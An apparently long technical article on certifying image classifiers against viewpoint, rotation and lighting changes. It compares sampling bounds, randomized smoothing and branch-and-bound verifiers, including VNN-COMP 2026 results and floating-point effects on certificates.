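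Although the Neural Mesh Renderer is differentiable, its gradients don't support the argument either, because they aren't the true derivatives of the image. Kato and colleagues point out that the true derivative of a pixel's colour with respect to the position of a mesh face's corner is zero almost everywhere, which is useless for training. They therefore replace each jump in colour with a gradual ramp when they calculate gradients. If moving a corner by two pixels would turn a black pixel white, the reported gradient is 0.5 per pixel, but the actual colour doesn't change for most of that distance and then changes by 1.

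The renderer uses the ramp only to calculate gradients, and its images are the same as a standard rasteriser's. It also sets the gradient to zero when moving the corner would change the pixel's colour in the opposite direction to the one training calls for. The largest gradient therefore can't serve as L, because it doesn't describe how the images the classifier receives change. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) adds that no gradient reaches faces hidden behind others, although a hidden face may be the next to appear when the camera moves.

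This also affects Hamdi and Ghanem's error estimate for their integrals, which assumes that a Lipschitz constant limits the slopes. They never calculate one, and the assumption generally fails for rasterised images.

These jumps come from rendering three-dimensional objects in this way, and other semantic changes need not produce them. Wang and colleagues prove that rotating a photograph with ordinary interpolation between its pixels changes each pixel at a limited rate. Durand and colleagues derive a constant from a formula for a flat, unobstructed sign.

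### What a map can still settle

These limits don't apply to failures that a map finds. A counterexample is valid without a value for L, a smooth renderer or a minimum number of samples, and it gives engineers a specific image to examine.

Searches like GeoRobust's are most convincing when used this way. GeoRobust lowered InceptionV3's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 73.6% to 28.2%, and ResNet50's from 78.4% to 54.0%, using rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and 10% changes of scale. Each additional error is a real failure, whether or not the estimated bounds are correct. These changes differ from turning an object in three dimensions, but the two networks rank in the same order as in Hamdi and Ghanem's results.

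A clean map can support a conditional claim. If the lowest score on a two-parameter grid is s, the map is a proof for any L below

(2s − 1) / (h√2)

With s = 0.95 and h = 3, this is 0.21 per degree. Publishing that number beside the map would show readers what they must assume for the map to count as proof, and let them compare it with the slopes in the network's other maps. If neighbouring points on the map of another chair score 0.95 and 0.05, the slope between them reaches at least 0.3 per degree, and anyone who assumes 0.21 for the first chair needs a reason to think that chair is different.

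## What can be guaranteed from random samples

Even without knowing L, we can use random samples to prove an upper bound on the fraction of the parameter space where the classifier fails, but this doesn't rule out failures.

### Counting failures

Suppose the classifier fails on a share p of the parameter space. A random point avoids the failures with probability 1 − p, and N independent random points all avoid them with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were large, N successes in a row would be a remarkable coincidence. With 95% confidence we can reject every p that makes the coincidence less likely than 5%, which leaves

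p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Each of Hamdi and Ghanem's two-parameter maps has about 4,000 points and covers 36,000 square degrees. If a classifier succeeded at 4,000 points chosen at random from such a map, we could say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 0.075% of the area. That still allows 27 square degrees of failures, enough for a square patch about 5° wide.

Raising the confidence to 99.9% only raises the limit to 0.17%. Lowering the limit on the failing area to one square degree takes 108,000 points, or 11 seconds on the computer we assumed earlier. If any points fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula from 1934, replaces the 3/N rule. One failure in 4,000 gives a limit of 0.12%.

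The limit holds for any number of parameters, even if the rendered image changes abruptly as they vary. But when there are many parameters, a small share of the space can still span a wide range of each one. With eight parameters, a box that fills 0.075% of the space can span 41% of every parameter's range, which is 146° for an angle that varies over 360°.

A regular grid doesn't support the same conclusion, because its points aren't random. Suppose the failures form vertical strips 1° wide, one midway between each pair of neighbouring columns on a 3° grid. The classifier then fails on a third of the map, yet it succeeds at every grid point. Shifting the whole grid by a random amount hardly helps, because that is one random draw instead of 4,000, and the shifted grid still misses every strip two times out of three.

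The grid is better at finding compact patches, though. It can't miss a square patch 3° wide, whereas 4,000 random points have a 37% chance of missing a given patch of that size. With only two parameters, neither method takes much compute, so it makes sense to use both.

Random points would also improve Hamdi and Ghanem's robust regions, whose growing algorithm measures scores only at the corners. Once a box has stopped growing, testing new random points inside it would give an upper bound on the share of the box that fails. In the earlier example of a 10° trap in a 90° by 60° box, about 160 random points would find the trap 95% of the time. The points have to be new because the algorithm used the old scores to choose the box.

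Drawing azimuth and elevation uniformly gives overhead views too much weight, as the flat map does, but drawing the sine of the elevation uniformly instead makes every camera direction equally likely. Neither method protects against a person who deliberately searches for an angle where the classifier fails, or a robot whose camera happens to stay at such an angle all day.

### Using the scores as well: CC-Cert

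Counting successes ignores how narrow each one was. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) measures how far the classifier's scores move, to get more information from each sample.

They start from a photograph and compute d, half the gap between its two highest scores. They then apply a random change, such as a rotation, and measure Z, the largest change in any label's score. If Z is less than d, the answer can't have changed, because the top score has lost less than half the gap and its rivals have each gained less than half. The probability of a changed answer is therefore at most the probability that Z reaches d. The Chernoff–Cramér inequality limits this for any positive number t:

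P(Z ≥ d) ≤ (average of e^(tZ)) / e^(td)

Pautov and colleagues estimate the average from 200 random changes, compute a bound for each of 500 values of t, and take the lowest. They repeat this 30 times, keep the largest result, and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin. The method needs only the original classifier's scores and doesn't modify the classifier.

An ordinary network correctly classified 73.4% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at every rotation on a coarse grid spanning 10° either way. CC-Cert certified 71.0% of the images with a failure probability below 10^−4, and 64.6% with a failure probability below 10^−10.

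The last figure is suspicious because it rests on 6,000 samples per image, while counting would need 30 billion. If a trap covers one millionth of the parameter range, all 6,000 samples miss it 99.4% of the time, and the method then returns the same bound as if the trap didn't exist.

The theorem behind CC-Cert avoids this problem by assuming that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about equal to its average. Under that assumption, the chance that the bound is too low is about 5 × 10^−15. But the assumption excludes the small, deep traps that make semantic maps worrying. If the scores barely change outside such a trap, the standard deviation is about 1,000 times the average at the values of t that matter here. The theorem then shows only that the bound has at most a 99.99% chance of being too low, which is no guarantee.

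In the CC-Cert paper's own results for combined changes of scale and brightness, the method certified 10.4% of the CIFAR-10 images at the 10^−10 level, but only 10.2% passed at every grid setting. If both figures come from the same 500 images, at least one certified image failed at one of the grid's few settings. Pautov and colleagues leave worst-case changes to future work. To support a bound of one in 10,000 on the failure probability, I would rather see 30,000 successful samples, because that test needs no assumption about the scores.

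### Replacing the classifier by a vote

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every point of a region, but for a modified classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a tight version for pixel noise. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) moves the noise from the pixels to parameters such as a rotation angle.

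On a semantic map it works like this. To classify the object at u, a computer draws many random offsets from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, renders the object at each shifted position and runs the original classifier on every render. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. From the counts, the computer calculates a lower bound p_A on the winner's true share of the vote and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every parameter value within a distance

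r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. With σ = 10°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is 12.8°.

Suppose the vote at an azimuth of 40° is 90% for "chair". In the worst case, all the failures are on one side, with the classifier answering "chair" up to 52.8° and never beyond it. The vote for "chair" then falls as the starting angle increases, reaching 50% at 52.8°. With any other arrangement of failures, it falls more slowly. "Chair" therefore keeps its majority from 27.2° to 52.8°, wherever the failures are.

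This argument needs no Lipschitz constant for the classifier or the renderer, because averaging limits how fast the share of the vote can change. With σ = 10°, the limit is 0.04 per degree, even if the original score jumps from 1 to 0 at a single angle. The jumps in rasterised images, which invalidated the grid argument, therefore don't affect this one.

The vote counts come from random samples, so the radius holds only with a stated confidence. If "chair" wins 900 of 1,000 votes, allowing for a 0.1% chance of error lowers the radius from 12.8° to about 11°. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 24.6° with 1,000 votes and 38° with 100,000.

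Covering a whole map takes many such votes. For Hamdi and Ghanem's range, 120 circles with a radius of 12.8° are enough, one around each centre, if the bounds at every centre are at least as good as 0.9 and 0.1. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 12%, so each vote would need a stricter limit on its error probability. The number of centres also grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

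### What the vote hides

A certificate for the smoothed classifier doesn't carry over to the original one. Suppose the original classifier recognises the chair at every angle except those from 39° to 41°. At 40° it is wrong, but only 8% of the random offsets land in that range, so "chair" wins with 92% of the vote. The formula then certifies about 14° on either side of an angle where the original classifier fails. The same is true of pixel noise. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, describes the certificate as applying to the smoothed model.

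This is fine for a rendered object, where people can use the smoothed classifier in place of the original because the renderer can supply as many nearby views as the vote needs. A single photograph supplies only one view, and it may hide surfaces that would be visible if the camera moved 10° around the object.

Computing time is a second obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that each image usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of classifier runs.

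### Rotating and adjusting a photograph

Missing views aren't a problem for changes within the picture plane, such as rotation, because a computer can produce the rotated picture from the original photograph. However, the radius formula assumes that two changes in a row equal one combined change. Rotating a digital picture by 15° twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it by 30° once, because the computer has to estimate colours between pixels each time.

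Fischer and colleagues handle interpolation error by smoothing twice. They bound the error, then use pixel noise to make the inner classifier insensitive to errors of that size. After the conference version, they fixed a bug and corrected their tables. In one ImageNet setting, the corrected results certify 9% of images for rotations up to 30°, taking about 100 seconds per image. They expect the error bound to hold for 97% of images. For ImageNet, they estimated each image's error from ten random rotations instead of computing its maximum, so the result formally covers only random rotations.

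Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, removed that restriction. They smooth directly over brightness, contrast, blur and shifts, for which two changes do combine into one. For rotation they drop the random angles and go back to a grid:

1. Rotate the photograph to a series of closely spaced angles.
2. Compute a proved limit on how far, in pixel values, any rotation in between can be from its nearest neighbour on the grid.
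3. Smooth the classifier with pixel noise and check that its certified pixel radius exceeds this limit at every grid angle.

This is the Lipschitz argument for a grid. The rotation's constant is computed from the photograph, and the network's constant comes from the noise. Only the votes are random, so the certificate covers every angle in the range.

TSS certified 30.4% of 500 ImageNet images for every rotation within 30°. Under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the same smoothed classifier got 37.8% right, so its true robust accuracy on those images probably lies between the two figures. An ordinary network scored 37.0% under such attacks, so smoothing provided a guarantee for rotation but hardly any extra robustness. Smoothing helped much more with brightness. TSS certified 70.0% of images for changes of up to 40%, while attacks cut the ordinary network's accuracy to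 18.4%.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) handles combinations of changes more flexibly. It bounds how fast the smoothed score can change along a path through the parameter space, computing the bound numerically where no formula exists. With 1,000 votes per image, it certified 46% of 500 ImageNet images for brightness changes of up to 0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction. The paper reports 2% for TSS on the same task.

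For shifts alone, they report 49% for their own method and 28% for TSS. But Li and colleagues certified 50.0% with TSS for shifts of up to 100 pixels, a range that includes all the shifts in their comparison, so the gap may come from differences in training or in the number of votes.

Korzh and colleagues say in the 2023 preprint that General Lipschitz doesn't support rotation. They also don't analyze the error of the numerical bound, so the stated 0.1% chance of error covers the vote count but not the numerical approximation.

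### Moving the camera

Smoothing over real changes of viewpoint requires a source for the missing views. Ruan and colleagues, whose viewpoint training appeared earlier, supply them in their ViewRS method by fitting a NeRF to many pictures of each object. They then smooth over six camera parameters, using 1,000 renders per object and allowing a 0.1% chance of error.

ViewRS certified 41% of the test objects for an ordinary ResNet50 and 77% after viewpoint training. The average radius rose from 0.105 to 0.150, in units scaled to each parameter's range. A radius of 0.1 allows a turn of 18° in the rotation with the widest range, but only 7° and 3° in the other two. Because the radius is a Euclidean distance, a full 18° turn leaves no room for any other movement.

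Every certificate starts from the object's usual viewpoint, where classifiers do best, so these figures are weak evidence about unusual poses. They also apply only to the NeRF's pictures. In the *ViewFool* experiments, failures caused by shifting the camera often disappeared when the researchers rendered the same view from the original model, and correct classifications may not carry over perfectly either.

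Camera-motion smoothing applies the same idea to a camera moving through a room. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues built a dataset for this called MetaRoom, which includes a dense point cloud of each scene (a large set of measured points on its surfaces). A computer can project these points to produce the picture from any nearby camera position. The certificate holds for the smoothed classifier under every camera movement within the radius, at the confidence level the user chooses for the vote. But it depends on a detailed scan of the scene, which a robot entering an unfamiliar room doesn't have.

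The alternative to a vote is a deterministic bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a MetaRoom task for verifiers, with camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°. The networks had only four or six convolutional layers, and the images were 32 by 56 pixels.

The table compares the guarantees. Each confidence level applies to one image or object at a time.

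| Method | What it guarantees | For which classifier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 4,000 successes | At most 0.075% of the range fails | Original | 95% |
| CC-Cert, Pautov and colleagues | The answer changes on less than a chosen share of the range | Original | Very high, if the assumption about the scores holds |
| Double smoothing, Fischer and colleagues | No rotation within the radius changes the answer | Smoothed over angles and pixel noise | 99%, for images that meet the error bound |
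| TSS rotation, Li and colleagues | No rotation within 30° changes the answer | Smoothed over pixel noise | 99.9% |
| General Lipschitz, Korzh and colleagues | No brightness change, shift or similar change in the range alters the answer | Smoothed over those parameters | 99.9%, before numerical error |
| ViewRS, Ruan and colleagues | No camera movement within the radius changes the answer | Smoothed over NeRF renders | 99.9% |

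### Inventing the missing views

Newer work has extended smoothing in several directions, but it still needs extra views. *GSmooth* (2022) was already designed for complex image changes that the earlier theory couldn't handle. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) covers the actions of robots that steer by camera rather than a classifier's labels. In 2026, Durand and colleagues still described robustness to camera motion as an open problem.

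The most direct attempt to classify by vote from a single picture uses radar images. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to turn one radar image of a vehicle into images from other azimuths and elevations. The classifier labels each generated view, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

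Brignac and colleagues report that, on 500 radar images of ten vehicle types, a vote over ten generated views raised accuracy from 90% to 94.7%. Under one strong pixel attack, the undefended classifier got every image wrong, while the vote still got 94.2% right. The attacks tamper with the radar image and don't test a change of viewpoint. The paper reports accuracy under attack but no certified radius.

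Certifying robustness to viewpoint would require a bound on the generator's error. A perfect generator would produce the same set of views wherever the original camera stood, so the vote would never change. A real generator has to fill in the hidden side of the object, and the result may depend on which side it received. Fischer and colleagues could bound the corresponding error for rotated photographs because interpolation follows a known formula. For a generator, which is a second neural network, someone would have to prove how much the output can change as the camera moves.

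## Proving one region of the map and covering the rest

To prove that a classifier is right everywhere in a region, a verifier has to deal with all of the region's images at once. The methods that do this by computing bounds share a four-step recipe:

1. Take a box of parameter values, such as azimuths from 0° to 10° and elevations from 20° to 30°.
2. Compute a set that contains every image the box can produce.
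3. Compute a lower bound on the margin over that set. If the bound is positive, the classifier is right throughout the box.
4. If it isn't, split the box into smaller ones and start again with each.

Most verifiers also test individual points before they split a box, because one wrong answer refutes the claim for the whole box. When a bound fails, *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) traces the worst output in its enclosure back to an input and runs the network on that input. When the time runs out, each cell of the map is proved, refuted or undecided. A refuted cell contains at least one failure, though the classifier may be right in most of it, and an undecided cell may contain no failures at all.

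The second step depends on the kind of change. When a photograph rotates or a camera turns in front of a flat sign, a formula gives the range of values each pixel can take. For a three-dimensional object, the verifier must also determine which surfaces each pixel might show.

### A picture with two pixels

Suppose a picture has two pixels and one semantic parameter u, which runs from 0 to 1. The renderer produces x = (u, 1 − u), so the first pixel brightens as the second darkens. The classifier's margin is

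m = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

(Verifiers usually compare raw outputs instead of softmax scores, which keeps the sign of the margin the same but allows its size to exceed 1.) The two pixels always add up to 1, so the true margin is 0.5 for every u.

The simplest way to bound the images is to record the range of each pixel separately. When u runs from 0 to 1, each pixel also runs from 0 to 1, so these ranges allow a sum anywhere from 0 to 2 and a margin as low as −0.5. The proof fails, so we split the range of u.

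| Cells | Range of x₁ + x₂ in each cell | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.25 |

With two cells the bound is 0, which still allows a tie. With four cells it is 0.25, which proves the classifier is right for every u. A cell of width w gives a bound of 0.5 − w, so three equal cells would also be enough.

The −0.5 in the first row comes from the image (1, 1), in which both pixels are white. The classifier does get that image wrong, but no value of u produces it. A more precise analysis of the network would not have helped, because the second step of the recipe introduces the error.

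A verifier that keeps the formulas for the pixels doesn't need to split the range. It adds u and 1 − u to get exactly 1, and proves a margin of 0.5 for the whole range.

### From intervals to straight lines

Interval bound propagation applies the first calculation to a whole network. It starts with a range for each pixel and computes a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. It is very fast, but at every layer it treats the units as if they varied independently, even though they all depend on the same input.

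*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the loss with a toy network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder. One unit computes 2x + 3y from the intruder's distance x and angle y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The steering angle must stay below 20. For x from 4 to 6 and y from 1 to 5, intervals allow an output of 22, but reaching it would require the same x to be 6 in one unit and 4 in the other. Subtracting the formulas themselves gives an output of x + 2y, which is at most 16.

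Their verifier, ReluVal, can carry such a formula through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the cell. If the sign can change, it goes back to plain numbers and loses the dependence. CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), instead bounds each unit's response between two straight lines, which keeps some of the dependence.

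A second classifier for the two-pixel picture shows how this works. Its margin is

m = 0.6 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁

Here x₁ − x₂ equals 2u − 1, which changes sign at u = 0.5. The true margin falls from 0.6 at u = 0 to 0.1 at u = 0.5, then rises back to 0.6. Plain intervals give a lower bound of −0.4.

For a better bound we need a line that never rises above the ReLU. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz for every z. Putting z = 2u − 1 into the margin gives

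m ≥ 0.6 + α(2u − 1) − u

The right-hand side falls to −0.4 at u = 1 when α = 0, and at u = 0 when α = 1. When α = 0.5, the terms in u cancel and the bound is exactly 0.1, which is positive and so completes the proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a successor called α-CROWN, which searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search makes the bound looser but not unsound.

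### Splitting the box or splitting the network

The loop of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the property holds if the lower bound is positive on every part, and a single counterexample ends the search.

We can also split a region by the sign of a ReLU's input, rather than into boxes of parameters. In the second example, if the input is negative, u is below 0.5 and the margin is 0.6 − u. If the input is positive, u is above 0.5 and the margin is u − 0.4. Both margins are at least 0.1, and neither needs an approximation. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of signs, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, but a verifier can often dismiss a whole branch after fixing the signs of only a few ReLUs.

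Verifiers for pixel noise mostly split ReLUs because splitting the input is impractical. Halving the range of every value in a 224 by 224 colour image once would produce 2^150,528 boxes. A semantic map has only a few parameters, so splitting its input is practical. Smaller parameter boxes also have tighter sets of images, which ReLU splitting can't provide. In the first example, no amount of ReLU splitting can prove the property for the box that contains the image (1, 1). *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) adds that input splitting works with any activation function, whereas splitting units doesn't give a complete method for networks with smooth activations such as sigmoids.

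The work still grows quickly with the number of parameters. With four divisions per parameter, two parameters need 16 cells, five need 1,024 and eight need 65,536. A thin margin makes this growth much faster. If the true margin in the first example were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the cells would have to be narrower than 0.05, so at least 21 would be needed. With 21 divisions per parameter, five parameters need about 4 million cells and eight need about 38 billion.

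These counts assume cells of equal size. In practice, a verifier splits only the cells whose bounds fail, so it can cover a wide plateau with a few large cells and do most of its splitting near the edges. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also trims the parts of a cell that the bounds already show to be safe. Tighter bounds help most, because they allow larger cells in every dimension.

Unlike the Lipschitz argument, this recipe also works with rasterised images. If a pixel jumps from black to white somewhere in a cell, the second step gives it a range from 0 to 1. Splitting can't remove the jump, since some cell will always contain it, so the proof succeeds only if the classifier's label stays the same with either colour. Similarly, a cell containing a point where the margin is exactly zero may stay undecided however small it gets.

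### What verifiers can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on the same tasks, on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools, up from seven the year before. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

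α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182, and gave one incorrect answer. Vibecheck came a close second, settling 3,108 tasks with no incorrect answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came third and fourth.

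The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the tasks most relevant to image classifiers and semantic maps.

| Tasks | What may change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | Pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 photographs | Pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet photographs | Pixels | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 photographs | Pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
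| Binarised networks, traffic signs | Pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| dist_shift, handwritten digits | A learned shear | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| cGAN, pictures of a vehicle | Distance and four noise inputs | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | Position, heading and two noise inputs | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | Camera movement, given as pixel ranges | 93 | 6 | 1 |

VGG-16 is a deeper version of the VGG-11 network that Hamdi and Ghanem mapped. It has 138 million weights and takes full-size ImageNet photographs, which only probabilistic methods could handle in Li and colleagues' 2020 comparison. But there are only 18 tasks, and some of them allow only one pixel to change.

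The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 weights, and each pixel may change by only 1/255, yet 77 of 200 tasks remained undecided. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer and ResNet sets and left out tasks that a basic form of CROWN could already prove, so the results understate what the tool can do on typical images. The traffic-sign networks use only +1 and −1 as weights in most layers, and no tool proved any of their tasks.

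Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. I wouldn't rely on that result, because the transformer set leaves out nearly all tasks with known counterexamples, so a tool that reported every task as safe would probably get full marks. On dist_shift, which does contain failures, ACT received seven penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples.

More time helps only up to a point. On six networks trained to be easier to certify, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks (5%) within a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. The rate reached 14% for one network. The 2,994 unfinished tasks alone took about 35 days of computing.

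### Tasks with semantic inputs

The last four rows of the table are the closest the competition comes to a semantic map. In dist_shift, a learned generator shears a handwritten digit and a classifier labels the result. Six tools settled all 72 tasks. But the verifier varies the generator's internal coordinates, so a proof doesn't directly give a range of shear angles.

The cGAN tasks do have an input with a plain meaning, the distance to a vehicle. A generator draws the vehicle at the requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A failure may therefore come from either network, and a proof doesn't apply to real photographs. LinearizeNN uses a similar generator to draw what an aircraft's camera would see on a taxiway, then passes the picture to the network that steers the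 aircraft.

Verifiers settled nearly all of these tasks, although the cGAN networks have up to 68 million weights. This result fits the argument for splitting a few meaningful inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the ranges in the cGAN tasks are small, so a full map would need many such proofs.

Each MetaRoom task starts from a camera movement, but the verifier receives only a range of values for each pixel. If those ranges contain every image the movement can produce, the 93 proofs also hold for the camera movements. The six refutations may not, because the misclassified image might match no camera position, like (1, 1) in the two-pixel example. Refuting a cell of a semantic map requires a parameter value whose rendered image is misclassified.

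The same competition also lets us compare sampling and proof directly. SobolBox searches for failures with well-spread samples and an optimiser, and declares many tasks safe when it finds none. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. On LinearizeNN, it agreed with the verifiers on all 60 tasks. On cGAN, it received two penalties, and the counts suggest that it declared two tasks safe although they contained failures.

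### Which counterexamples count

Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate a task's limits by a small tolerance, which changes the question being tested. For example, if a verifier proves a classifier correct for azimuths from 0° to 10° and another tool finds a failure at 10.00001°, both results are correct, but only the proof answers the original question, because the failure is outside the specified range.

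Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie within the stated limits exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of the standard software for executing networks and check the output:

- If the output breaks the requirement exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that claimed a proof.
- If it does so only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a rival that claimed a proof.

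The second case exists because two computers can disagree about an output very close to zero. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible but still dependent on that software. A semantic map would also need a fixed version of the renderer.

### What rounding does to a proof

Most proofs assume the network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. On a machine that keeps seven digits, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that parallel hardware may also change the order of its sums from one run to the next.

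Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters for a certifier whose own calculations are exact. He found false certificates for three ordinarily trained image classifiers, but only when the permitted change to the image was between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, his search found no failure near any certified test image.

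Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while accuracy barely changed. On handwritten digits, the altered network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, he found such counterexamples for 370 of the certified images, or 7.9%.

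So rounding is a minor risk for a network from a trusted source but a serious one for a network that someone may have tampered with. Murray's own certifier computes a separate limit on the rounding error and requires the margin to exceed that too. It takes milliseconds per image, but so far it handles only fully connected networks, which excludes all four classifiers Hamdi and Ghanem mapped.

For other networks, reporting the smallest lower bound among the proved cells would help, because a bound of 0.25 leaves plenty of room for ordinary rounding errors but one of 0.000001 may leave none.

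### What the certificate must say

A finished certificate should let another person repeat the proof and see exactly what it covers. It needs at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Each one's range and units, and the values of everything held fixed |
| Scene | The object's shape and surface, the background and the lighting |
| Renderer | Version and settings, and how the verifier bounded its images |
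| Network | The exact file, the preparation of the image, the number format and the software that runs it |
| Proof | The required label, the verifier and its settings, and the smallest proved margin |
| Result | The shares of the range proved, refuted and undecided, with the counterexamples |

The certificate's network entry has to identify the network file itself, for example by a checksum. VNN-LIB, the language in which competitors receive their tasks, describes the permitted inputs and outputs but keeps the network in a separate file, and the description is designed to fit any network with matching inputs and outputs. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add a way to state the number format, which the first version lacked. They also stress the need to record the versions of both the language and the network format, which people sometimes omit.

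VNN-LIB has no sines or cosines, which are needed to model a turning camera. The verifier's user must therefore either include the renderer in the network file or convert its images to pixel ranges beforehand, as in MetaRoom. In the second case, the proof also depends on the conversion, so the certificate should include the program that did it.

Compressing the network after the proof generally invalidates the certificate, because it changes the weights. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a verifier that can cover a range of values for each weight. Allowing for errors of the size that 8-bit compression causes in one layer of a digit classifier, the verifier proved 69 of 100 images safe and left the rest undecided. For networks too large for exact analysis, the tool has a second mode, based on sampling, that gives only a statistical guarantee, so the certificate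 must include the mode used.

The last row should give shares of the parameter range, not of the number of cells. A verifier splits difficult areas into many tiny cells, so the undecided cells may be half of the total but cover only 3% of the map. On a flat map, the shares also give overhead views too much weight.

Suppose 96% of Hamdi and Ghanem's range is proved, 1% is refuted and 3% is undecided. The classifier then fails on at most 4% of the map. The failing share could be far smaller, because a refuted cell may contain only a tiny failing region. Splitting the refuted cells further would give a tighter estimate. A verifier can also try to prove that the classifier chooses a wrong label throughout a cell, which would give a proven lower limit on the failing area.

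Random samples can cover the undecided cells, which take up 1,080 square degrees in this example. If the classifier is right at 4,000 random points in those cells, the earlier 95% limit of 0.075% on the error rate applies to that area alone. This limits the area of errors there to 0.8 square degrees, compared with 27 when sampling the whole map. The certificate should report this limit separately from the proved share, because the proof doesn't depend on chance.

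## Bounding images when the change has a formula

It is easiest to bound all the images that a box of parameters can produce when a formula computes each new pixel from the original image and the parameters. Such formulas exist for changes in brightness, hue, rotation and scale, and in the view of a flat surface from a moving camera.

### Putting the change inside the network

Mohapatra and colleagues write the change as extra layers in front of the classifier, a method they call Semantify-NN. The enlarged network takes the semantic parameters as input, so existing verifiers can work on it directly.

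Brightness and contrast are the simplest case. Suppose we multiply a pixel x by 1 + c, add b, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The result is

ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1)

For a given photograph x is a constant, so this is an ordinary ReLU layer with b and c as inputs.

A ReLU layer can also represent a hue change, because a pixel's red, green and blue values are piecewise linear functions of its hue. The table gives the average hue change, out of 360°, that Mohapatra and colleagues certified for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10.

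| How the images are bounded | Hue change |
|---|---|
| One size of range for all pixels | 0.2° |
| A separate range for each pixel | 1.7° |
| Extra layers | 21° |
| Extra layers, with splitting | 58° |
| Smallest failure found by a grid search | 87° |

The first two rows let the pixels vary independently, which caused the problem in the two-pixel example. The extra layers tie all the pixels to a single hue. Mohapatra and colleagues tested each of 200 images against one randomly chosen wrong label, so a certificate against every wrong label would cover a smaller change.

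Rotation is much harder to bound. As a picture turns, each original pixel affects a given new pixel only over a tiny range of angles. Plotted against angle, that effect is a narrow spike, which straight lines enclose only loosely. On MNIST, whose images are handwritten digits 28 pixels square, a single pass certified rotations of 0.6° on average for one network. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it certified 0.008°.

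Mohapatra and colleagues then split the range into pieces of half a degree and each piece into 100 slices. They computed the range of every unit in each slice, merged the results, and built one set of straight-line bounds for the whole piece. This takes much less computation than proving each slice separately, and it raised the averages to 43° or more on MNIST and 11° for the CIFAR-10 network. A grid search against that CIFAR-10 network found failures at 31° on average, which leaves a gap of about 20° where the network is neither proven robust nor shown to fail.

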